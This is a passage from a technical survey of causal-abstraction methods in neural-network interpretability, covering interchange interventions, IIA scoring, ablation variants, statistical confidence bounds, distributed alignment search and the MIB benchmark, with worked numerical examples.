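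Ordinary questions about months can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Eight months after January and twenty months after January are both September, although S is 9 in one case and 21 in the other, so both hypotheses predict "September" when activations are swapped between these questions in either direction. Feucht and colleagues instead swapped activations from a question about months into a plain addition prompt such as "a+b=", where the answer is a number. The model should output 9 after one swap and 21 after the other if the activations carry S, but both swaps should have the same effect if they carry only a position on the circle.

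The results supported S. In the 18th layer, swaps from month questions produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never produced the name of a month. This figure includes a strange "echo" in which the model output the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes must come from converting the sum rather than adding. In the opposite direction, activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to unrelated month questions, and such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

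Feucht and colleagues had used DAS to decide where to look. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the number of steps separately, with an IIA between 93.4% and 98.7% on the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, they could no longer swap these cleanly, but they could swap the result. The model's errors also fit this account. It was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger and had to wrap round to January, whereas moving round a circle should be equally easy from any starting point.

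The swaps show that the model computes a sum, and other evidence suggests that it does so in a decimal format. Using probes trained on plain addition, Feucht and colleagues found patterns in the activations that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. Resetting the patterns changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, but only after the researchers amplified the patterns tenfold. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write these patterns. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

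For weekdays, the researchers had assumed that Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, but swaps from weekday questions into addition prompts gave sums that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. With this new numbering, they could predict the results of the reverse swaps reasonably well. In the experiment with the repeating patterns, however, the numbering that worked best made Saturday 0 and Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The interventions did correct a value that the researchers had chosen wrongly, which supports the reply to the subjectivity objection. But a numbering chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand, and two numberings that disagree leave the hypothesis incomplete. The hypothesis is better supported for months and hours. The study covers one model and only questions about moving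 forward in time, and it does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

### When a hypothesis is only partly right

Many hypotheses get a middling score, and a researcher cannot tell from an IIA of 78% what is wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out which inputs the hypothesis works for. They discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, then find the best alignment they can. Next they swap activations between every pair of the remaining inputs, in both directions, and draw a graph that links two inputs if the hypothesis correctly predicts both results. In this graph they look for large groups, or "buckets", in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, to guard against a bucket that is just a lucky selection of inputs.

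They tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that they had trained to evaluate a logical formula:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

Each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is a simple comparison between two symbols in the input. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an inadequate hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer $o_5$. This hypothesis scored about 0.78 at one location in the seventh layer. The graph divided the inputs into two buckets, one where $o_4 = o_1 \land o_2$ was true and one where it was false. Swaps within a bucket usually matched the hypothesis, but swaps between buckets often didn't.

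This is what we would expect if the location carried $o_3$ and not $o_5$. A swap would then give the network the source's $o_3$ and leave it with the base's $o_4$, while the hypothesis assumes that both come from the source. The two outputs differ only if the source's $o_3$ is false and the inputs have different values of $o_4$. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, $o_4$ is true a quarter of the time, and the probability of a mismatch is

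$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

A location that encoded $o_3$ perfectly would therefore score about 81% when tested for $o_5$, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues observed. Their score was middling because they tested for $o_5$ at a location that aligned well with $o_3$.

They then added $o_4$ to the hypothesis, found a location where it scored almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure at an earlier location where it scored less well. There the buckets separated according to $o_1$. Starting from the output alone, they had recovered every intermediate step of the formula. They conclude that the network uses this form rather than the equivalent $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$. The near-perfect result for $o_4$ is good evidence for that, because the second form never computes $o_4$. They do not report searching for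 $o_1 \lor o_3$ and $o_2 \lor o_3$, which a direct comparison would also have required.

In a more realistic test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of the possible links were present in the graph. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, which confirmed what earlier researchers found by checking the positions one at a time. When Li and colleagues selected new inputs by these positions, the IIA was 90%. It rose to 98% when a classifier selected them using features from a sparse autoencoder, so position in the list does not fully account for where the hypothesis works.

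A high score within a bucket is weak evidence if the swaps in it aren't supposed to change the answer. Li and colleagues also tried to isolate the activations with which Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. The alignment scored just 14.3% overall, but English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities formed groups with an IIA of about 98%. They take this to mean that the alignment preserves a few coarse language clusters but fails to represent language in general. The high scores don't fully support even the claim about clusters. If both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay "English" after the swap, so a swap that did nothing would pass. Such a swap would also pass in the logic task when $o_4$ is true, since the answer is then always "true". The bucket in the ten-statement test is better evidence, because its questions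 concern different positions and a successful swap has to change the answer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from, and that they have tried it mainly on hypotheses with a single variable. A person must also look at the buckets and work out which variable distinguishes them. That was easy for a formula with three parts, but several hundred sentences in a bucket may have many things in common.

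## Running interchange interventions and scoring the result

To perform an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the source input and stores the activations paired with a high-level variable, then runs it on the base input with those activations inserted. The researcher then compares the network's output with the high-level model's output after the matching swap of that variable's value.

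*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this to the language model Alpaca, using questions about whether an amount of money falls within a price bracket. One hypothesis has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound. Suppose the base is 1.50 dollars with a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50, and the source is 9.50 dollars with a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer to both is "No", because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. The variable is false on the base and true on the source. Swapping in the source's value makes the high-level model treat the base amount as above the lower bound. The base amount is also below the upper bound, so the high-level model's answer becomes "Yes". Alpaca passes this test if it outputs "Yes" after the matching swap, although "Yes" is wrong for both inputs.

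In Geiger and colleagues' general theory, the activations that the network has on an input stand for the value that the variable has on that input, so the researcher never has to specify which pattern of activations means "above the lower bound". If two inputs produce identical activations but different values of the variable, the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

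*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines IIA, the share of these tests that the network passes, over every ordered pair of inputs. In slightly simpler notation,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in I}\mathbf{1}\Big[H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{A\leftarrow A(s)}(b)\Big]$$

where $I$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $H$ is the high-level model, $N$ is the network, $V$ is the variable and $A$ is the set of activations paired with it. $V(s)$ and $A(s)$ are their values on the source. The term in brackets counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For a language model, the output is usually the most likely next word.

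If the base and source were always the same input, swaps would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers average over a sample.

A high-level model with several variables also predicts what happens when we set more than one at once, each from a different source. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the hierarchical equality task with three shapes. Its 81 possible inputs give 6,561 base-source pairs for each variable and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, and the network passes every test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show a looser version on GPT-2 with *pyvene*, a software library for such experiments. They start with the base "The capital of Spain is" and insert the activations for "language" from "The language of Spain is" and those for "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". "Italian" then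 appears among the model's five most likely next words.

### A correct network that fails the test

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* includes a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer to "$a$ and $b$" on all four inputs.

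| a | b | h1 | h2 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false | false | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | false |

The high-level model copies $a$ into one variable and $b$ into another, and returns "true" if both are true. The alignment pairs the copy of $a$ with $h_1$ and the copy of $b$ with $h_2$. Each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs allows one interchange intervention per variable, so we can run 32 in total. Six of them fail, each time because the high-level model returns "true" and the network returns "false".

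| Neuron swapped | Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | h1 + h2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (true, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| h1 | (false, true) | (true, true) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| h1 | (false, true) | (true, false) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
| h2 | (true, true) | (false, true) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| h2 | (true, false) | (true, true) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| h2 | (true, false) | (false, true) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |

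The network passes the other 26, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Four of the failures depend on the rule that a total of exactly 1 counts as false. If it counted as true, the IIA would be 93.75%.

The failures come from the two small weights of 0.05. When $a$ and $b$ are both true, the large weights contribute only 0.95, and the total reaches 1.05 only if both small weights contribute too. On an ordinary input, they always do. A swap can combine an $h_1$ from an input where $a$ is true with an $h_2$ from an input where $b$ is true, while leaving out one or both of the small contributions.

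Neither the network's behaviour nor a probe would have revealed this. The network's output is always correct, and a probe could read $a$ perfectly from $h_1$, which is at least 0.45 when $a$ is true and at most 0.05 when it is false. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would make all 32 interventions succeed without changing the output on any ordinary input. A single step of retraining can also repair the network.

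### What other interventions insert

Researchers can overwrite activations with many other values besides the ones they take on a source input. Geiger and colleagues describe the main methods in the same terms and match each method with a small high-level model.

| Intervention | What the researcher inserts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | The activations' values on a chosen source input | Do they play the role of this variable? |
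| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the behaviour depend on them? |
| Mean ablation | Their average over many inputs | Does the behaviour depend on how they vary between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | Their values on another, randomly chosen input | Does it matter which input they came from? |
| Path patching | The values they would have if one earlier part had changed | Does that earlier part affect the output through them? |
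| Causal scrubbing | Values from random inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | Does the behaviour survive the changes that should be harmless? |
| Steering | Their current values plus a fixed vector | Can we push the output in a chosen direction? |

An ablation removes a part's normal contribution, much as a lesion study in neuroscience tests what an animal can no longer do after brain damage. In Network A, the adder in which L3 holds x + y, the average value of L3 over single-digit inputs is 9. Mean ablation on the input (1, 3, 5) therefore sets L3 to 9, and the output becomes 14. Swapping in L3 from (4, 5, 6) also gave 14, but the researcher uses a different comparison for each method. After an ablation, she compares the 14 with the normal output of 9 and concludes that the network depends on L3. After an interchange intervention, she compares it with the high-level model's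 prediction of 14, and the match is evidence that L3 carries the sum.

The high-level model for an ablation has only an input, an output and a switch for whether the ablation was applied. It contains no variable for the concept, so an ablation can show that a network uses something but not how. An ablation would also not reveal the flaw in the conjunction network, because setting $h_1$ to 0 makes every output false, just as it would in a network that implemented "$a$ and $b$" perfectly.

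"Activation patching" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it only for interchange interventions, while others include ablations. Geiger and colleagues suggest using it for any intervention on a network's hidden activations. Researchers often use it to measure how much of the effect of changing the input passes through one place in the network. In Network A, changing the input from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 9 to 15, a total effect of 6. Keeping the original input but giving L3 its value from the new one raises the output to 14, so the indirect effect through L3 is 5. Changing the input while holding L3 at its old value of 4 gives 10, a direct effect of 1. These figures measure how much L3 matters for this pair of inputs without requiring a hypothesis about what L3 represents.

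Path patching measures how much of an intervention's effect passes through a single route. Suppose a neuron $s$ feeds into $r = s + 1$ and $f = 2s$, and the output is $r + f$. If $s$ is 2 on the base and 5 on the source, swapping in the source value raises the output from 7 to 16. To isolate the route through $r$, the researcher first runs the base with $s$ set to 5 and records that $r$ becomes 6. She then runs the base again, leaving $s$ at 2 and setting only $r$ to 6. The output is 10, so the route through $r$ accounts for 3 points of the 9-point increase.

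Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis by replacing activations in every way that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. The score is the share of normal performance that survives. In Network A, the hypothesis is that L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers, L1 carries the third and L2 is irrelevant. On the base (1, 3, 5), the researcher can take L3 from any input whose first two numbers add up to 4, such as (2, 2, 8), L1 from any input whose third number is 5, such as (7, 0, 5), and L2 from any input at all. The output is still 9, as it should be. The same hypothesis is wrong for Network B, which holds x, y and z in L1, L2 and L3. With the same replacements for L1 and L3, and L2 taken from (3, 6, 1), Network B's output is 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 instead of 9.

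Scrubbing uses the high-level model to choose replacement inputs but never intervenes on that model. Because the output should stay the same, some errors are hard to detect. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the output depends on L2's copy of the first number. If she scrubs L2 alone, she replaces it only with values from inputs with the same first number, and the output doesn't change. An interchange intervention could expose the mistake by giving L2 a value from an input with a different first number, because the output would stay the same where her hypothesis predicts a change.

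Steering aims to control a model. In one example, Wu and colleagues add the vector for "happy" or "sad" to the activations of a small story-writing model at every layer and every step. Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but that the ability to control a network does not imply a successful interchange analysis. For example, a steering vector might change an activation that has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on that activation would do nothing, because the source and base inputs would always give it the same value.

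### What to compare a score with

The conjunction network's IIA of 81.25% is only 6.25 percentage points above what a network would score by always answering "false", because the high-level model outputs "false" in 24 of the 32 interventions. Of the eight interventions that should give "true", the network passes only the two in which the base and the source are both (true, true), so the swap changes nothing.

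Chance accuracy can be high in language experiments too. Wu and colleagues tested where Pythia-6.9B stores gender, using prompts such as "Sarah walked because" and a list of 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. If source names were drawn uniformly from that list, always answering "he" would score 82%.

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) avoids part of this problem by choosing pairs for which the predicted output always differs from the output without a swap. A swap with no effect then scores zero. In the conjunction network, eight interventions should change the answer, and the network passes four of them. But choosing pairs this way would leave out two of the network's six failures, in which the answer should have stayed "true" but changed. Results for both kinds of pair are therefore worth reporting.

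Swapping in activations from the same input should change nothing, so it is a useful check on the experiment's code. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) ran this control on a multimodal model, which kept its original answer in all 128 trials. Only 112 of those answers were correct, but that doesn't affect the control, which tests only whether the procedure changes the model's answer.

Researchers often leave out inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network miscalculates the variable on the source input, the stored activations may carry that wrong value faithfully, but the intervention will still count against the alignment. Pythia got every prompt right in the gender experiment, so the problem didn't arise. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that process text and images, intervenes only on pairs where the model correctly tells the safe case from the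 unsafe one, so its results apply only to such pairs and can't explain the model's mistakes. Feucht and colleagues learned where Llama's errors with months come from partly by also intervening on questions it had answered wrongly.

A random choice of activations is another useful comparison. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and tested smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test swapped each remaining neuron with 10% probability in both networks and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. Keeping the neurons that varied most between inputs gave 99.0% agreement, while keeping a random half gave 95.4%, so a score of 95% in this setting would be no evidence for any particular choice of neurons.

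If a method searches for an alignment, the researcher should also try it on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise the IIA of small random networks that performed at chance, but could raise it in very wide ones.

Researchers can also swap the entire activation vector at a location instead of only the part a method selected. This involves no learning, so it shows how much influence the network itself passes through that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used this swap to check DAS on a small language model judging a film review. Just before the output, swapping the whole vector shifted the log odds of "terrible" over "great" exactly as much as replacing the whole input would. A single direction found by DAS shifted them 2.98 times as far. This is possible because the effects of separate parts roughly add up, and the rest of the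 vector shifted the log odds in the opposite direction by about 1.98 times the whole vector's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the way DAS is usually trained, which rewards larger effects.

IIA can hide such an excess because it measures only how often the model gives the predicted answer. If swapping the whole vector produces that answer on every pair, swapping along a direction with three times the effect also scores 100%. However, the whole vector is a poor benchmark when a test requires other variables to stay unchanged, because swapping it replaces them too.

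Methods should be compared using the same data and amount of training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports higher IIA than the published results for DAS, but with more data and more training. When these were matched, the two methods performed about equally well. The success rate can also depend on the direction of a swap. In the same paper, swaps from questions with digits as answer labels into questions with the original labels succeeded on 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. Swaps in the other direction succeeded on only 45.3% to 49.3%, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly.

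A method that learns an alignment from some pairs should be scored on others, because it may have fitted quirks of the first set. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model picks the larger of several numbers, reports its scores on 400 held-out pairs with error bars of one standard error. For a pass-or-fail score on 400 independent tests, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

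### Sampling error and choosing tests after seeing results

The 81.25% for the conjunction network is exact because there are only 32 possible interventions. For larger networks, IIA is an estimate, and Asiaee asks researchers to declare which inputs and interventions the average covers. That choice can affect the score more than the choice of method. When Asiaee swapped each neuron in the digit network with 50% probability instead of 10%, agreement for the best smaller version fell from 99.0% to 68.9%.

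If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true score lies within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. This is Hoeffding's bound, and it works for any score between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), 1,000 tests give a margin of 4.3 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 18,400 tests.

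Repeating an intervention on the same pair in different layers doesn't provide independent tests. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* reports that none of 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, but notes that these were repeated interventions on 16 pairs. With 384 independent failures, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.8%, but with 16 we could only say it was below about 17%.

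The bound also fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, since a running average will sometimes drift above the target by luck. Asiaee addresses this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability. The simplest version gives the interval after test $n$ an error allowance of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the testing goes on. This widens the margin after 1,000 tests from 4.3 points to 9.5.

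A more efficient version treats the tests as a series of bets. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the researcher can rule out any value for which the gambler reaches $20. This narrows the interval quickly when the results hardly vary. For the smaller network with 99.0% agreement, Asiaee needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 90% by betting, compared with 1,141 using the Hoeffding version.

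Selection causes a similar problem: if a researcher tries 100 locations and reports the best, luck has probably inflated its score. She can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by 100, which widens the fixed-sample margin after 1,000 tests from 4.3 to 6.4 points. Or she can choose the location using one set of pairs and measure its score on a fresh set.

Researchers can also run more of the kind of test that has been failing, as long as they weight the results to correct for the imbalance. Suppose a difficult kind of pair makes up 10% of the declared population but 40% of the tests. Each difficult pair should then count as a quarter of a test, and each of the others as one and a half. Researchers must set the sampling probabilities for each test before seeing its result. Asiaee suggests that oversampling failures helps more with finding failures than with confirming high scores, but there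 is little evidence that it helps with either. In a comparison with five runs per method, ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of tests needed for both purposes.

Asiaee acknowledges that none of these corrections shows whether the high-level model is a good explanation. The betting method also certified a score of at least 90% for the random half of the digit network's neurons, after just 249 tests.

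## Finding the activations that carry a variable

To swap a variable in a network, a researcher has to know which activations carry it. We could check every neuron in the three-neuron adder by hand, but BERT has 12 layers, and each holds 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. The variable could be in any subset of these numbers, or in a pattern spread across all of them.

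### Alignments with neurons and with coordinates

Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own separate set of neurons. Write $\Pi_V$ for the neurons paired with the variable $V$, and $\tau_V$ for the function that converts their activations into a value of $V$. No neuron belongs to two variables, and some belong to none. Together these functions form a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the high-level model. The high-level model $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that sets all the neurons of one or more variables,

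$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The two sides are the two routes that Beckers and Halpern described. In Network A, $\Pi_{S1}$ contains only L3, and $\tau_{S1}$ leaves its value unchanged. In Network B, $\Pi_{S1}$ contains L1 and L2, and $\tau_{S1}$ adds their values.

The network may have many more connections than the high-level model. S1 depends only on x and y, but the neurons that carry it could also receive input from z, as long as z never changes the value of S1. A small model can therefore be an abstraction of a network with fully connected layers.

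Distributed abstraction drops the requirement that each variable has its own neurons. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that re-expresses $h$ as a new list of coordinates, $z = \phi(h)$, and $\Pi_V$ is now a set of these coordinates. Two variables can then share every neuron and still have separate coordinates. To swap $V$, the researcher copies its coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base, and converts the result back into activations:

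$$h' = \phi^{-1}(z'), \qquad z'_j = \begin{cases}\phi(h_{\text{source}})_j & \text{if } j \in \Pi_V\\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $\phi$ leaves $h$ unchanged, the coordinates are the neurons and the swap is an ordinary interchange intervention. Otherwise, a neuron's new value may depend on both the base and the source, so the swap does not replace the neuron's equation with a constant. Geiger and colleagues call this a "soft" intervention on the neurons. It is still an ordinary intervention on the new coordinates, because the coordinates in $\Pi_V$ take the source's values whatever the base input is.

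### The search of 2021

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues grounded the method in constructive abstraction and looked for alignments by trying many locations in turn. They tested it on Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), a set of sentence pairs generated from templates. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

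The algorithm that produced the correct labels works up a tree. It finds the relation between each pair of corresponding words, combines these into relations between phrases, and ends with the relation between the whole sentences. To find out whether a trained network did something similar, the researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. On a deliberately hard test set, BERT reached 88.5% accuracy and the LSTM reached 46.3%. Without its earlier training on ordinary text, BERT reached only about 49%.

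They tested 13 high-level models, each with one intermediate variable from the tree, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases (for example, "odd idea" and "idea"). For each variable they tried dozens of locations in BERT, each the entire activation vector for one token at one layer. Because they could not test every location, they considered only the tokens for the relevant words and the special tokens that BERT adds to its input. At each location they swapped activations between the two examples in every ordered pair, using all one million pairs drawn from 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly.

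They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded, rather than reporting the share of successful swaps as their main result. This group is a stricter version of Li and colleagues' buckets, because the abstraction holds in it without exception. The group also had to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

BERT's largest group for the object noun phrases contained 383 of the 1,000 examples. It came from the fourth layer, at the token for the adjective in the first sentence's object. For the other 12 variables, BERT's largest groups had between 55 and 214 examples. The LSTM's largest groups had at most 25 examples for any variable, and only 7 for the object noun phrases.

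This is good evidence that BERT's internal structure resembled the tree more than the LSTM's did. The evidence for the exact variable is weaker. A rival hypothesis that added the first sentence's subject noun to the four object words produced a group of 372, almost as large as the group of 383. The rule about changed answers was also lenient, because a group with tens of thousands of pairs needed only one swap that changed the answer. Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to the examples in the group, which leaves out more than 60% of the sample.

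They also trained probes to read the relation between the object noun phrases, and the probes succeeded at nearly all the locations, while swaps worked at only a few. The search was therefore much more selective than probing, but it could only accept or reject a token's whole vector. If that vector carries several variables, swapping it changes them all.

### Why a search over neurons can fail

One refinement is to search for a group of neurons within the vector. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 601 million groups of 16 neurons from 32 in a small network would take about $6 \times 10^8$ seconds, or 19 years. They estimated that testing every group of 32 from BERT's 768 neurons at one layer and token would take $2 \times 10^{58}$ seconds.

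Even an exhaustive search fails if no group of neurons carries the variable by itself. The same paper shows this with another small network that computes "$a$ and $b$":

$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we pair $a$ with $h_1$ and $b$ with $h_2$, then run the base input (false, true) with $a$ taken from the source input (true, true). Both variables are now true in the high-level model, so it returns "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs "false". This alignment fails on 2 of the 32 possible swaps.

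The two weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is simply the input rotated by 20 degrees. We can undo the rotation with new coordinates:

$$z_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = a, \qquad z_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = b$$

If we swap $z_1$ or $z_2$ instead of a neuron, all 32 swaps succeed, even though the network is unchanged. The failure came from assuming that each variable had its own neuron, when nothing in the network's training encouraged that arrangement.

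### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns suitable coordinates from examples. The alignment map is a rotation, $\phi(h) = Qh$, and the variable gets $k$ of the new coordinates. Let $R$ be the matrix of the $k$ corresponding rows of $Q$. Each row is a direction in activation space, and the rows are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

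1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with random orthonormal directions $R$.
3. Take a base input and a source input, and run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to its source value. Its output is the target answer.
4. Run the network on the base with the activations at the chosen place replaced by

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

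5. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error. The weights of the network stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs held out of training.

The formula in step 4 is the general swap written for a rotation. $Rh$ gives the variable's coordinates in the activations, the difference in brackets is the change needed in those coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ converts that change back into activations. Everything at right angles to the chosen directions keeps its base value.

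Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) on the base and (0, 2) on the source, and the variable has the single direction $R = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ on the base and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on the source, so it has to rise by 0.71. Converting that back adds 0.5 to each neuron:

$$h' = (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5)$$

The two neurons' activations now add up to 2, as they did on the source input, and the first still exceeds the second by 1, as it did on the base input.

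S1 needed both L1 and L2 in Network B, but the same single direction within them is enough to carry it. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes L1 and L2 from (1, 3) to (3.5, 5.5), and the output is 3.5 + 5.5 + 5 = 14, as the high-level model predicts.

If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own rows of $Q$. Training then swaps either one variable or several at once from different sources. This encourages the search to separate the variables, since a direction that mixes two variables will produce wrong answers when only one should change.

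### What DAS found that neurons had hidden

On the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with a search over groups of neurons. They also converted the best directions DAS learned into the nearest alignment with individual neurons. The table gives the IIA (chance is about 0.50) for the high-level model that computes both equalities.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
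|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons per layer | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 32 neurons per layer | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons nearest to the DAS directions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

A researcher who tested only the neurons in layer 1 would probably have rejected a hypothesis that fits the network perfectly. The scores in later layers may be low because the network has already combined the two equalities into its answer, leaving no separate values to swap.

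The search over neurons was a weak baseline, however. It covered only 32 blocks of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary, so another group of neurons might have scored higher than 0.60. The DAS scores are also for training pairs, not held-out ones. That matters less than usual because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles and could hardly have memorised 640,000 training examples.

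The paper's entailment experiment with BERT shows the same contrast. For a high-level model with one variable for negation and one for word entailment, DAS assigned each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions in the ninth layer. It reached an IIA of 1.00, while the nearest alignment with individual neurons reached 0.51.

DAS took about eight minutes on the equality network and 18 on BERT, but the researcher still had to choose where to search and how many dimensions to allow each variable. The number of dimensions affected the result. In the equality network with 16 neurons per layer, one dimension per variable gave an IIA of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. With eight dimensions each, the two equality variables together took up all 16 dimensions of the layer.

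*Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions $k$ along with the directions, so researchers don't have to choose it. The paper applied the method to Alpaca's price questions and concluded that the model used two true-or-false variables, one for each end of the price bracket. This was important in 2023 because Alpaca was far larger than the networks in earlier studies, and nobody had trained it to follow that algorithm. A later method, HyperDAS, trains a second network to choose the token position.

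### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has a track for locating causal variables. The track supplies the language models, the high-level models and fixed pairs of base and source inputs. A submission consists of an invertible map, the coordinates paired with the variable, and a rule for choosing the token position. For most tasks, the score is IIA on inputs that the language model answers correctly.

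One task uses multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The high-level model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the options in the base question have the letters X, C, P and A, and the answer is C. In the source question the letters are K, B, Q and D, and the answer is D. If we replace the base question's position with the source's, the model should choose the fourth option in the base question and answer A. If we replace the letter instead, it should answer D. The benchmark includes such pairs because they separate two variables that are otherwise easy to confuse.

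Other tasks use school science questions in the same format, two-digit addition, and facts about cities. In the addition task, the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. With the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. In the city task, swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not the answers to questions about its country or language.

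Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that start from features chosen without reference to the high-level model. These were individual neurons, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). A learned mask then selected the features that gave the highest IIA. The simplest method swapped the entire vector.

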